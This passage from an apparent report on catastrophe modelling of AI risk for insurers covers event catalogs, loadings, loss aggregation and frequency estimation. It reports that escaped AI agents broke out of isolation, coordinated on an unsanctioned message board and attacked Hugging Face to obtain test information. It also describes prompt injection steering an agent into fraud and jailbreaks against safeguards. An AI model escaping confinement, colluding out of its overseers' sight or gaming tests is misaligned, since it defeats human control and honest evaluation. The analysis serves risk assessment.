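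In a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) describe generative AI as both creating new risks and amplifying existing ones. A mixed model fits that description best. Insurers can keep the parts of their cyber models that they can check and add a separate event for the faulty update that makes hospital software recommend wrong doses.

### Loading a pandemic model

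AI could affect how often someone releases a pathogen, deliberately or by accident, but it has no obvious effect on how often a virus passes from bats to people. If a pandemic model includes only natural outbreaks, the modeler has to add human-caused releases before adjusting their frequency for AI.

The best-known numbers come from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 scenarios for what AI might be able to do by early 2026. In one, AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments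 that have gone wrong. On that condition, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. As a loading on rate, this is

a = 1.5% ÷ 0.3% − 1 = 4, or 400%

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that score until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

The risk may not now be 1.5% a year, because experts who didn't expect AI to pass the test until the 2030s may have pictured a system with much broader abilities than o3. The risk also depends on safeguards. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had to keep their models closed and guard against jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's refusals), and gene synthesis companies had to screen customers and orders. Those measures would cut the loading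 from about 317% to about 33%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with a different result. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. The main measure was whether a participant could complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

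The novices in the AI group showed no detectable advantage in laboratory work, although they had access to o3, the model that had matched the top virologists on the written test. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did get further through most of the steps. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and didn't test what AI could do for a trained biologist.

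In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the wet lab results came out. Their median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

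The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeed, compared with 5% of those without it. In that case, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in success rates roughly doubled the estimated risk. This makes sense if much of the risk comes from people who are already skilled. The estimate also covers accidental leaks, and helping novices would not directly affect leaks from established laboratories.

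The forecasting study and the trial both predate current AI models, and no similar trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. A modeler could start with a yearly rate of 0.3% for human-caused releases and try loadings of 0%, 133% and 400%, giving yearly rates of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.5%. Reporting all three results would be better than averaging them, because little evidence supports any particular weighting. Neither study estimates how much deadlier an AI-assisted pathogen would be, so a severity loading would be little more than a guess.

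### Counting each event once

A mixed model can easily count the same event twice. Suppose an insurer's cyber team gives a worm a yearly rate of 2%, then raises it to 3% with a 50% AI loading. Another team lists AI-built worms at 1% in a separate catalog of AI events. Combining the two gives 4% instead of 3%, because the 1% added to the cyber model and the 1% in the AI catalog represent the same worms. If each worm causes a $500 million loss, the mistake adds $5 million to the average annual loss.

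Double counting can also happen inside a single model. If the 2% rate comes from claims up to 2026, it probably already reflects some AI-assisted worms. A loading for the whole effect of AI would count those again. The modeler needs to know which years the original rate covers and add a loading only for the change since then.

The epidemic forecast has a subtler version of this problem. The 0.3% figure is a forecast for 2028 with no conditions attached, so it already allows for some chance that AI would pass the virology test in time. Suppose one expert gave both of the median figures and thought there was a 10% chance of a pass by early 2026. If r is the risk without a pass, then

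0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × r

which gives r ≈ 0.17%. For this expert, a pass makes the risk nine times as high, although dividing 1.5% by 0.3% suggests five.

To prevent double counting, the modeler should assign each event to one catalog and tag it with AI's role. Events already in an existing catalog stay there, and the AI catalog includes only events that no other catalog contains. Policy type is a poor basis for assigning events, because one event can lead to claims under several types of policy.

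Allianz's four categories of AI loss, which IT-Online describes, make useful tags:

- **Direct:** AI is the main cause of the harm, such as wrong advice that costs a client money.
- **Related:** AI is an important factor, but the loss comes from a wider business or legal problem, such as shareholders suing over exaggerated claims about AI.
- **Accelerated:** AI enables or increases malicious activity, such as hacking or fraud.
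- **Dependency:** Something else starts the event, but reliance on AI makes it worse.

With invented rates for everything except the pandemic rows, a small combined catalog might look like this:

| Event | Home | AI's role | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm built without AI | Cyber | None | 2% |
| Worm built with AI | Cyber | Accelerated | 1% |
| Flood at a data center that hosts AI services | Cyber | Dependency | 1% |
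| Release of a pathogen without AI help | Pandemic | None | 0.3% |
| Release of a pathogen with AI help | Pandemic | Accelerated | 0.4% |
| Faulty model update that causes wrong doses | AI | Direct | 0.5% |
| Wave of shareholder lawsuits over AI claims | AI | Related | 2% |

The worm's loading now has its own row, because λ(1 + a) = λ + aλ. The 2% and 1% add up to the correct 3%, which the insurer can compare with its claims even if nobody can tell which worms involved AI. The pathogen rows treat the 0.3% forecast as the rate without AI, which is a simplification for the reason given above. To find the total AI risk, the insurer selects the tagged rows from all three homes.

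Dependency events add only their extra cost to the AI total. If a flood would cost $200 million without any reliance on AI and $260 million with it, the extra cost is $60 million, which averages $600,000 a year at an annual rate of 1%. The insurer's overall average annual loss should still include the full $260 million.

Some events could fit more than one tag. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that lead a company's AI agent to empty a bank account. The agent took a harmful action, which suggests "direct", but as part of a fraud, which suggests "accelerated". The modeler could tag every event by what started it, in this case the attacker, so that no loss appears under two tags.

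## Listing the events

A computer can't simulate an event from a catalog row that gives only a name and a rate. The row for the faulty update that made hospital software recommend wrong doses should give the trigger, which is the provider's release of a defective version, and the reach, which is every hospital and freight company whose software uses that version. It should also give the duration (three days), the detection time (how long the defect was active before someone who could respond noticed it), and the annual rate, which takes separate methods to estimate.

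Duration and detection time need separate columns because the relationship between them varies by event. People notice an outage within minutes, so its duration depends on how long the repair takes. Wrong doses continue until a pharmacist sees a pattern, so most of the duration is detection time. An intruder may copy files and leave weeks before anyone finds out, in which case detection takes longer than the intrusion.

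The trigger should be specific enough for people to agree later on whether it happened. An example is "a provider releases an update that gives wrong doses in at least 100 hospitals". "A language model gives bad advice" is too broad, because it happens all the time.

### Where one event stops and the next starts

The catalog also needs a rule for grouping losses into events. Reinsurance contracts for storms often have an hours clause, which treats all the wind damage within, say, 72 hours as one event. After September 11, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that the two aircraft were two events, and its insurers argued that they were one. The insurance covered up to about $3.5 billion per event, so counting two events could double the payout. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, whose policies were worded differently.

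A storm passes within days, but a flaw in an AI model can cause losses for months. Suppose a language model that accountants use misapplies one tax rule, and their clients lose $2 million a day for 120 days before anyone notices, or $240 million in total. Suppose also that flaws like this occur at a rate of 0.05 a year. A modeler who groups losses by cause records one $240 million event at that rate, while one who splits them into 72-hour periods, as the clause does, records 40 events of $6 million each, with a combined rate of 40 × 0.05 = 2 a year.

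| Rule | Size of each event | Annual rate | Average annual loss | Yearly chance of an event above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cause | $240 million | 0.05 | $12 million | 4.9% |
| By 72-hour window | $6 million | 2 | $12 million | 0% |

The 72-hour rule leaves the average annual loss unchanged but removes the catastrophe from the exceedance curve. The catastrophe is also missing from the separate curve for the year's total loss if the simulation draws the 40 windows independently. With independent draws averaging two a year, a year almost never has the 17 windows needed to pass $100 million, whereas in reality all 40 occur together or none do. A reinsurer who covers losses above $50 million per event would owe $190 million under the first rule and nothing under the 72-hour rule.

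Grouping losses by cause is clearly better here, but a cause can be defined too broadly. Every language model sometimes invents facts, and if that tendency counts as the cause, all losses from invented facts become a single event. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider specifying "unifying factors" in their aggregation clauses, the parts of a policy that determine which losses count as one. A catastrophe model needs a similar rule. One workable rule is that an event includes every loss from one dated change or decision, such as a software release, a break-in or a court ruling.

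This rule is awkward to apply in some cases. The provider may fix the tax flaw on day 120 while some accountants keep running an old copy for another year. Their later losses belong to the same event, although a court might blame the accountants for not updating. Other clients may learn of their losses only when the tax authority audits them years later. The catalog should still assign those losses to the original event, even if the claims fall under later policies.

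### CyberCube's six families

Laux and colleagues offer the most developed list of AI events from the insurance industry, organized into four dimensions. "Information" covers legal exposure from a model's design, inputs and outputs. "Intelligence" covers bad outputs and decisions, "tactics" covers AI as a tool for harm, and "technology stack" covers AI as a single point of failure. These dimensions contain six families of events, each with real incidents.

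| Family | What goes wrong | One incident |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a model gathers data or produces content breaks the law | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose pirated books it had used for training |
| Output generation failure | A person relies on a wrong answer | A plaintiff sued Microsoft after Bing's AI-assisted output confused him with a convicted terrorist |
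| Automated decision failure | A system makes a harmful decision itself | Air Canada had to honor a refund that its chatbot had made up |
| AI physical perils | An AI decision injures people or damages property | A jury found Tesla 33% liable for a fatal crash, and the victim's family won $243 million |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or attack it | An employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25.6 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues |
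| Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the AI technology stack fails or becomes unavailable | The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model after three days in June 2026 |

Most of these incidents harmed one firm or one family. Only the Fable withdrawal reached every user of a product at once. The scheme helps a modeler identify the kinds of loss to look for, but the modeler still has to work out what could cause each kind at thousands of firms at once. A faulty overnight update to every car of one make could be a catastrophe, while a single Tesla crash is not. Laux and colleagues draw this distinction for crime, where a faked video call targets one company but an AI-enabled worm could hit many.

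The families also overlap. Poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to corrupt a model, appears under both adversarial exploitation and supply chain failure. One defective model version could give wrong answers to people in some firms, make wrong decisions by itself in others, and misdirect machinery in a third group. To avoid counting it three times, the catalog should have one row per trigger and use the families as labels for the losses that follow. The scheme also lacks event rates and losses, so an insurer would have to supply them.

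### How one cause reaches many policies

The most familiar way for losses to accumulate is through a shared supplier. This single point of failure may be a foundation model provider, the cloud company that hosts its models, or a tool that developers use to connect models to other software. A repair at the supplier usually fixes the problem for everyone, so how long the event lasts depends largely on the supplier's repair time.

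Losses can also be correlated without a common supplier. Some attacks get around the safeguards of many companies' models, and each company must fix its own models, so some customers will stay exposed long after others are safe. A court can have a similar effect by ruling that a widespread practice is unlawful. Every firm that followed the practice may face claims, including firms that stopped years earlier, and no repair can shorten the event.

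Systemic losses can come from interactions between components, even when no single component fails. In the US "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, a large automated sell order set off a reaction among other trading programs, and share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. AI agents that buy and negotiate for firms could react to each other in a similar way. Trout and colleagues want modelers to include these multi-agent failures along with single points of failure and supply chain concentration. It is especially hard to specify in advance how far a multi-agent event would spread, because that depends on whose agents are dealing with each other that day.

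RAND identifies five accumulation mechanisms that overlap heavily with these. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they include universal attacks on many AI systems, dependence on common models and clouds, and "legal shock". The overlap is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be, because Sasha Romanosky co-wrote both RAND's report and the paper by Trout and colleagues. Another of RAND's mechanisms, AI as a "force multiplier" for existing cyberattacks, requires a loading on the cyber model rather than a new row.

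Hinton emphasizes that legal shocks come with a delay, and the Anthropic settlement is an example. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over training it had already done, and the court approved the settlement in 2026. If the trigger is the ruling, one row of the event list can contain claims over many years of past conduct.

Location is therefore a poor guide to an AI event's reach. Flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, according to a Gallagher Re report that Bolivar describes in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. The reach column for AI has to identify suppliers, model versions and practices instead of the coordinates a storm model would use.

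### What underwriters put on their list

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting businesses at Lloyd's, drafted 65 AI loss scenarios across ten classes of insurance. Its underwriting committees checked that each was technically possible, however unlikely. Members then answered questions about them in mid-2025. The association analyzed the four scenarios that received the most responses. It scored each out of 5 for viability and magnitude, then multiplied the two scores to get an overall impact.

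| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional's client wrong advice or service | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction takes a firm's systems down | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures its passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A manufacturer recalls a harmful product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

Viability reflects whether underwriters think firms already use AI in the way described and let it make real decisions, so it cannot be used as a rate. Magnitude is the loss as a share of a typical policy limit. A small policy that pays out in full therefore scores higher than a large one that pays half, so magnitude cannot be used as a loss amount.

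The groups were also tiny. The published percentages imply 19 respondents for wrong advice, 11 for the self-driving car, eight for the system failure and six for the recall, so the 58% who thought wrong advice might exhaust a policy's limit were 11 people. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer.

The scenarios are more useful as a checklist of consequences. Each describes a claim under one class of insurance, and a modeler can work back from it to triggers that would produce the same claim at a thousand firms in one week. For the system failure scenario, the triggers might be an outage at a shared provider, a bad update or a worm, and each needs its own row.

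Each row also needs a review date, as the product recall shows. It scored low because respondents thought manufacturers made little use of AI in design and production in 2025, but two-thirds of this small group of respondents expected that use to grow strongly within two to three years.

### The events insurers set aside

The Geneva Association (2025) sorts the risks of generative AI into seven domains: operational; cybersecurity and privacy; ethical; regulatory; reputational; workforce; and environmental, social and governance. None of these domain names mentions pathogens, though researchers on catastrophic risk tend to begin with such cases. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) name cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control as the harms that motivated their study, and they consulted 24 US experts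 on ways to prevent them.

Insurers have given these events some attention. Laux and colleagues include biological agents and the misdirection of critical infrastructure among their physical perils, but give no incident for either. Trout and colleagues discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control. They think insuring these risks will require special institutions, perhaps a mutual insurer owned by AI developers and backed by government.

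According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, insurance may become largely irrelevant if harm reaches a civilizational scale. An insurer can reasonably leave such harm out of its premiums for that reason, but the catalog should still list these events, because a government that backs the insurers would need the entries and smaller versions of the same events may be insurable. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers price hypothetical severe AI events, which would first require a list of those events.

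A single row for "biological and chemical misuse" would be a mistake because the two kinds of event are quite different. An AI-assisted pathogen already has a place in the pandemic catalog, and its effects could spread worldwide and last for years. A toxic chemical release might affect one district for a few hours, and people would usually notice it quickly. It resembles a terrorist attack or an industrial accident much more than a pandemic.

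For infrastructure, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as the trigger. A blackout could start with an AI-assisted attack or with an AI control system that miscalculates the load on a grid, and these need separate rows because different defenses would prevent them. The blackout would also shut down data centers and the AI services in them. Those outages are consequences of the same event and should not get their own rows.

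Loss of control has no natural end, so its duration is hard to specify. A modeler could split it by outcome. In the mildest version, which has already happened, AI agents leave the environment their developer confined them to, and the developer stops them within days. In a worse one, copies keep running for months on machines whose owners don't know about them. In the worst, nobody ever regains control, and the modeler would have to flag the row as irreversible because no finite number of days would describe it.

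### One real intrusion, many simulated ones

OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, five days after it began. OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out on July 20, nine days after it began.

Laux and colleagues describe the breach as the work of a single agent and classify it as an automated decision failure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. By METR's account, the breach was also a multi-agent event, and a catalog that recorded only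 one agent's bad decision would leave out how it grew.

Hugging Face announced that it had contained the breach, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). A modeler can use the breach as a seed event, changing its details to produce simulated events. Catastrophe modelers call the simulated events that are worse than the real one downward counterfactuals. The first row of the table is close to what happened, and the other rows are invented.

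| Target | Duration | Detection time | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing platform | 3 days | 5 days | The platform |
| Model-sharing platform | 3 days | 60 days | The platform, and every firm that downloaded a file the agents had altered |
| Payroll company | 3 days | 1 day | 5,000 employers who pay their staff late |
| Payroll company | 21 days | 20 days | The same employers, after several paydays with money going to the wrong accounts |
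| Regional power company | 2 days | Minutes | Everyone in the region |

The first two rows differ only in detection time, yet the reach grows from one firm to a large part of its customer base. With five targets, four durations and four detection times, the seed gives 80 simulated events. The modeler should delete combinations that make no sense, such as a blackout that goes unnoticed for 60 days.

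The remaining variants have to split one rate between them. If intrusions by escaped agents happen 0.4 times a year, variant k gets a rate of 0.4 × wₖ, where the weights wₖ add up to 1. If each of 80 variants had the full rate of 0.4, the model would generate an average of 32 intrusions a year.

The seed also helps in setting the weights. Laux and colleagues say the agents attacked to steal information for cheating on a test, while METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. On either account, the agents went after information about their task, and there is no sign that they were looking for money. Variants in which escaped agents rob a payroll company should therefore get a low weight unless firms are giving agents payroll work. A modeler who copied a criminal gang's target list would weight them too heavily. One incident is thin evidence for any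 weighting, but Laux and colleagues note that Anthropic has admitted to similar incidents, which could serve as further seeds.

### Events nobody listed

No one can prove that a catalog is complete. Even for natural disasters, insurers have paid for events their models didn't include. The 2011 floods in Thailand cost them more than $10 billion, and few had a model for flooding there.

A catalog built from past AI incidents would have large gaps, which would differ depending on the source. Hinton reports that 84% of the generative AI incidents in one database that RAND examined involved misinformation or deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people. In a database of lawsuits, 60% of the generative AI cases concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. A modeler relying on either database would have little reason to include an event such as a faulty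 update that changes drug doses.

A more systematic method is to go through the supply chain layer by layer. Laux and colleagues divide it into eight layers, from the lithography machines used in making chips to the applications that businesses use. For each layer, a modeler could ask what would happen if it stopped, gave wrong results or came under an attacker's control. That makes 24 questions, but none of them covers the withdrawal of Fable 5, which happened because a government intervened. Adding a fourth kind of failure, a ban by someone in authority, brings the number to 32, though a future event may require a fifth.

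A modeler can allow for surprises with a residual row called "unlisted", which has a rate and a range of losses but no trigger. One way to choose the rate starts from a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. If someone has recorded N incidents and n₁ types of incident have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is roughly

m = n₁ ÷ N

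With 100 incidents and 20 types seen only once, m is 20%. Suppose the listed events that cost more than $1 billion have a total rate of 0.02 a year. If the same share of large events is missing from the catalog, the unlisted row needs a rate of

0.02 × m ÷ (1 − m) = 0.02 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.005

The yearly chance of at least one loss above $1 billion then rises from 1.98% to 2.47%.

This estimate relies on two weak assumptions. The first is that future incidents will have the same mix as past ones. New AI models keep changing what can go wrong, so the true rate is more likely to be above the estimate than below it. The second is that a share measured on mostly small incidents also applies to very large ones.

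Even a rough residual row gives unlisted events some probability in the exceedance curve, and users can double the row's rate to see whether their decisions would change. But because the row has no trigger or reach, the modeler can't work out which firms would suffer losses or which policies would pay. An insurer could hold more capital because of the row, but couldn't use it to decide which customers to turn away or which safeguards to require.

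Pathogens and loss of control also do not belong in the residual row for unlisted events, because people can already describe them. The uncertainty is mainly about how often they would happen and how bad they would be.

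## Estimating frequencies without a loss history

Every row of the event catalog needs an annual rate, and AI catastrophes have left no record to take one from. Suppose that no single AI event has caused losses above $10 billion in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If such events happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of four years without one is exp(−4λ). The highest rate that still gives this record a 5% chance is

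λ = ln(20) ÷ 4 ≈ 3/4

or 0.75 a year, which is the 95% upper bound. At that rate a catastrophe would strike in more than half of all years, so four clean years rule out very little.

Growth in use weakens the evidence further. Suppose AI use doubles each year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8, and every unit carries the same risk. The four years hold 15 units of experience, so the bound is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 events per unit. The next year brings 16 units, so the bound for that year is about 3.2 events. As long as use keeps doubling, waiting won't bring the bound below 3, because each new year contains slightly more use than all earlier years together. An index of AI use that Trout and colleagues describe grew faster, by roughly 350% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, the bound for the next year would be about 10.5 events.

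These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and nobody expects ten such disasters next year. The bounds may still be too low, because some harm takes years to surface. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) gives the example of asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to mass lawsuits decades later. If only half the catastrophes that have already begun would have come to light by now, all the bounds double.

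Lowering the threshold to $1 billion adds Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to an otherwise empty record. But that settlement is little help in estimating how often a faulty update will harm patients in a thousand hospitals, so the modeler needs other evidence for that rate.

### Counting reported incidents

The most obvious substitute for a loss history is a database of smaller incidents. Allianz's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026) cites counts from the MIT AI Risk Initiative of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. That is average growth of 59% a year, near the top of the 29.7% to 62.2% range across Eling's four databases. The choice of database matters a great deal when extrapolating, because over five years the lowest of Eling's rates multiplies the count by 3.7 and the highest by 11.

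None of these figures measures how dangerous AI is. A count of reported incidents is the product of three things:

reported incidents = use × incidents per unit of use × share reported

Trout and colleagues try to separate growth in AI use from changes in the number of incidents per unit of use. Each year, their index of incidents doubled while use grew 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. They suggest that AI became more reliable and that users learned where to trust it. The fall could also reflect less reporting, if journalists lost interest in chatbot mistakes. If the share of incidents reported halved each year, actual incidents quadrupled each year, and incidents per unit of use fell by only about 21% in two years. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions.

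Many failures also never reach a database. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. Companies settle many lawsuits privately, and others take years to resolve. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Eling also distrusts the growth rates because a database may change its coverage.

For a catastrophe model, the size of the incidents is an even bigger problem. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) reports a Verisk analysis in which about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 potentially had some insurance impact. That includes potential claims of any size. To get from small losses to large ones, a modeler can assume that the yearly number of losses above x falls in proportion to x^(−α), as it roughly does for many kinds of disaster. Suppose ten AI losses a year exceed $10 million. The yearly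 rate of losses above $10 billion, a thousand times larger, is then 10 × 1,000^(−α):

| α | Annual rate above $10 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 1.3 | 0.0013 |

The rate varies by a factor of about 60 across values of α that would be hard to distinguish using a few years of small claims. The calculation also assumes that large losses arise in the same way as small ones. This is doubtful, because a small loss from a chatbot inventing a refund policy and a large loss from a defective model update have different causes.

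### Near misses

Near misses, also called precursors, are closer in kind to the catastrophe. If a team observes n of them in T years and judges that near miss k had a chance pₖ of becoming a catastrophe, its estimate of the rate is

λ ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ T

Suppose AI developers disclose four cases in one year of agents breaking into outside systems, and a panel estimates that the cases had a 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 2% chance of leading to a $10 billion loss. The sum of these gives an estimated rate of 0.045 such losses a year.

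The nuclear industry has used this method for decades. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) applied it to incidents at American reactors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated one severe core damage accident every few hundred reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They could calculate the chance that each incident would lead to core damage by using diagrams of the plant's safety systems to identify which had failed and which could still prevent the damage. For an escaped AI agent, there is no agreed list of the remaining barriers, so the panel's estimates of these chances are mostly opinion, and doubling them all would double the estimated rate.

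The method also makes a developer that searches its logs carefully look more dangerous than one that doesn't, because it will disclose more near misses. American aviation addresses this problem with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets crews report mistakes in confidence. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on that system, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Trout and colleagues also want a voluntary, anonymous NIST database, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Until such a reporting system exists, a rate estimated from near misses will depend heavily on which companies choose to publish.

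### Borrowing rates from older technology

Some AI events closely resemble other kinds of events with a longer history. In 2017, attackers spread the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, which cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Trout and colleagues put the US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Two such events in the ten years from 2017 to 2026 give a rate of 0.2 a year, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.7. Starting the count in the year of the first event raises the rate somewhat.

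The modeler then has to adjust the rate for AI. Suppose 50 ordinary software suppliers and five AI suppliers have enough reach to cause a loss of this size, and an AI update is twice as likely to go badly wrong as an ordinary one. The adjusted rate is 0.2 × (5 ÷ 50) × 2 = 0.04 a year. The 0.2 comes from real events, but the other inputs are invented, and a real modeler would have little evidence for the factor of two.

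Borrowing frequency estimates works best for outages. An AI service that runs in a single data center region goes down whenever that region does, so its outage rate is at least as high as the region's. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) cites a small literature on pricing insurance against cloud outages, which treats downtime as the random quantity. Short outages are common enough to count. A modeler still has to extrapolate to outages of several days, but these counts are a much better basis for that than AI incident reports.

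Borrowing failure rates from older technology works badly for wrong answers, which can go unnoticed for much longer than a crash. Trout and colleagues also observe that conventional software usually does the same thing every time and has a limited job, whereas agents accept open-ended instructions. There is no rate for that kind of failure to borrow from any older technology.

### Fault trees and event trees

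When nothing like an event has happened before, an engineer can break it into parts that do resemble past events. Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, does this with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows it through each safeguard that might stop it. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a safeguard that doesn't work, and traces back through the combinations of causes that could produce it.

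For the faulty update in hospital software, an event tree with invented numbers might look like this:

| Step | Frequency or chance |
|---|---|
| The provider builds a version that gets doses wrong | 2 a year |
| Testing before release misses the defect | 10% |
| A trial release to a few customers misses it too | 20% |
| Hospital staff fail to notice within a day | 30% |

Multiplying down the table gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012 a year. A fault tree can supply each percentage. For instance, testing misses the defect if the test set contains no dosing questions or if the system that grades the answers makes the same mistake. If these two causes are independent and have chances of 6% and 4.3%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94 × 0.957, or about 10%.

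The multiplication is correct only if each percentage is the chance of failure given that the earlier steps have failed. If the trial release relies on the same automated checks as the earlier testing, a defect that testing missed will probably get through the trial release too. Raising the trial release's chance of missing the defect from 20% to 80% increases the yearly rate from 0.012 to 0.048. Engineers call this kind of linked failure a common-cause failure, and it is a serious concern for AI because developers often use one language model to check another.

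*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, turns these techniques into a procedure for AI systems. Assessors look for hazards by working through a taxonomy of a system's aspects, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access to tools. They trace the pathways between each hazard and harm in society, working both forward from the hazard and backward from the harm. Then they assign bands of likelihood and severity, recording their evidence and assumptions, and a tool combines the results into a report card. This makes it easier to find the step on which two assessors disagree. But the likelihoods are still the assessors' judgments, and the bands are too broad for a catastrophe model.

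### From benchmark scores to attack rates

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has gone further toward actual numbers. Its researchers described a method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which contains nine models of different attacks. Each model multiplies a chain of factors:

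yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers divided an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' tactics, to estimate its chance of success. Experts judged how AI changes each factor, given an AI model's score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. The human experts gave their estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's reasoning and revise. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. They then drew a value for every factor at random from its estimated range, many thousands of times, to get a distribution of harm.

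Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year on large companies. Four steps must all succeed for an attempt to work, with chances of 50%, 40%, 25% and 20%, so 1% of attempts succeed, or two a year. At $5 million per successful attack, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Now suppose experts see an AI model's benchmark score and estimate that the model would raise the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to six a year, the chance of success to 1.5% and the harm per successful attack to $6 million. Successful attacks rise to 5.4 a year, which is the rate used in an event catalog, and the expected harm rises to $32.4 million a year. Comparing the two cases gives separate AI loadings of 2.7 for rate and 1.2 for severity.

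SaferAI's researchers found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, although the mechanism differed between models. These findings are experts' estimates of what AI would do, so actual attacks may not have increased by the same amounts. The link between a test score and real harm is the weakest part of the chain, as the wet lab trial with novices suggested. A benchmark stops being informative when AI models get nearly everything right, and the modeler has to find a harder one and ask the experts again.

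Chains also compound errors. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine. If the experts are too optimistic about all four factors, it could be wrong by a factor of 81.

### Weighting the experts

All these methods rely on expert judgment at some point, so it matters which experts the modeler trusts. A simple average gives overconfident and careful experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions.

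Each expert answers questions whose answers the modeler knows or soon will, such as how many hours a major AI service was down last quarter. For each one the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, meant to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of exceeding the truth. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into the four resulting intervals in proportions of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is

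C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2n Σ s ln(s ÷ p))

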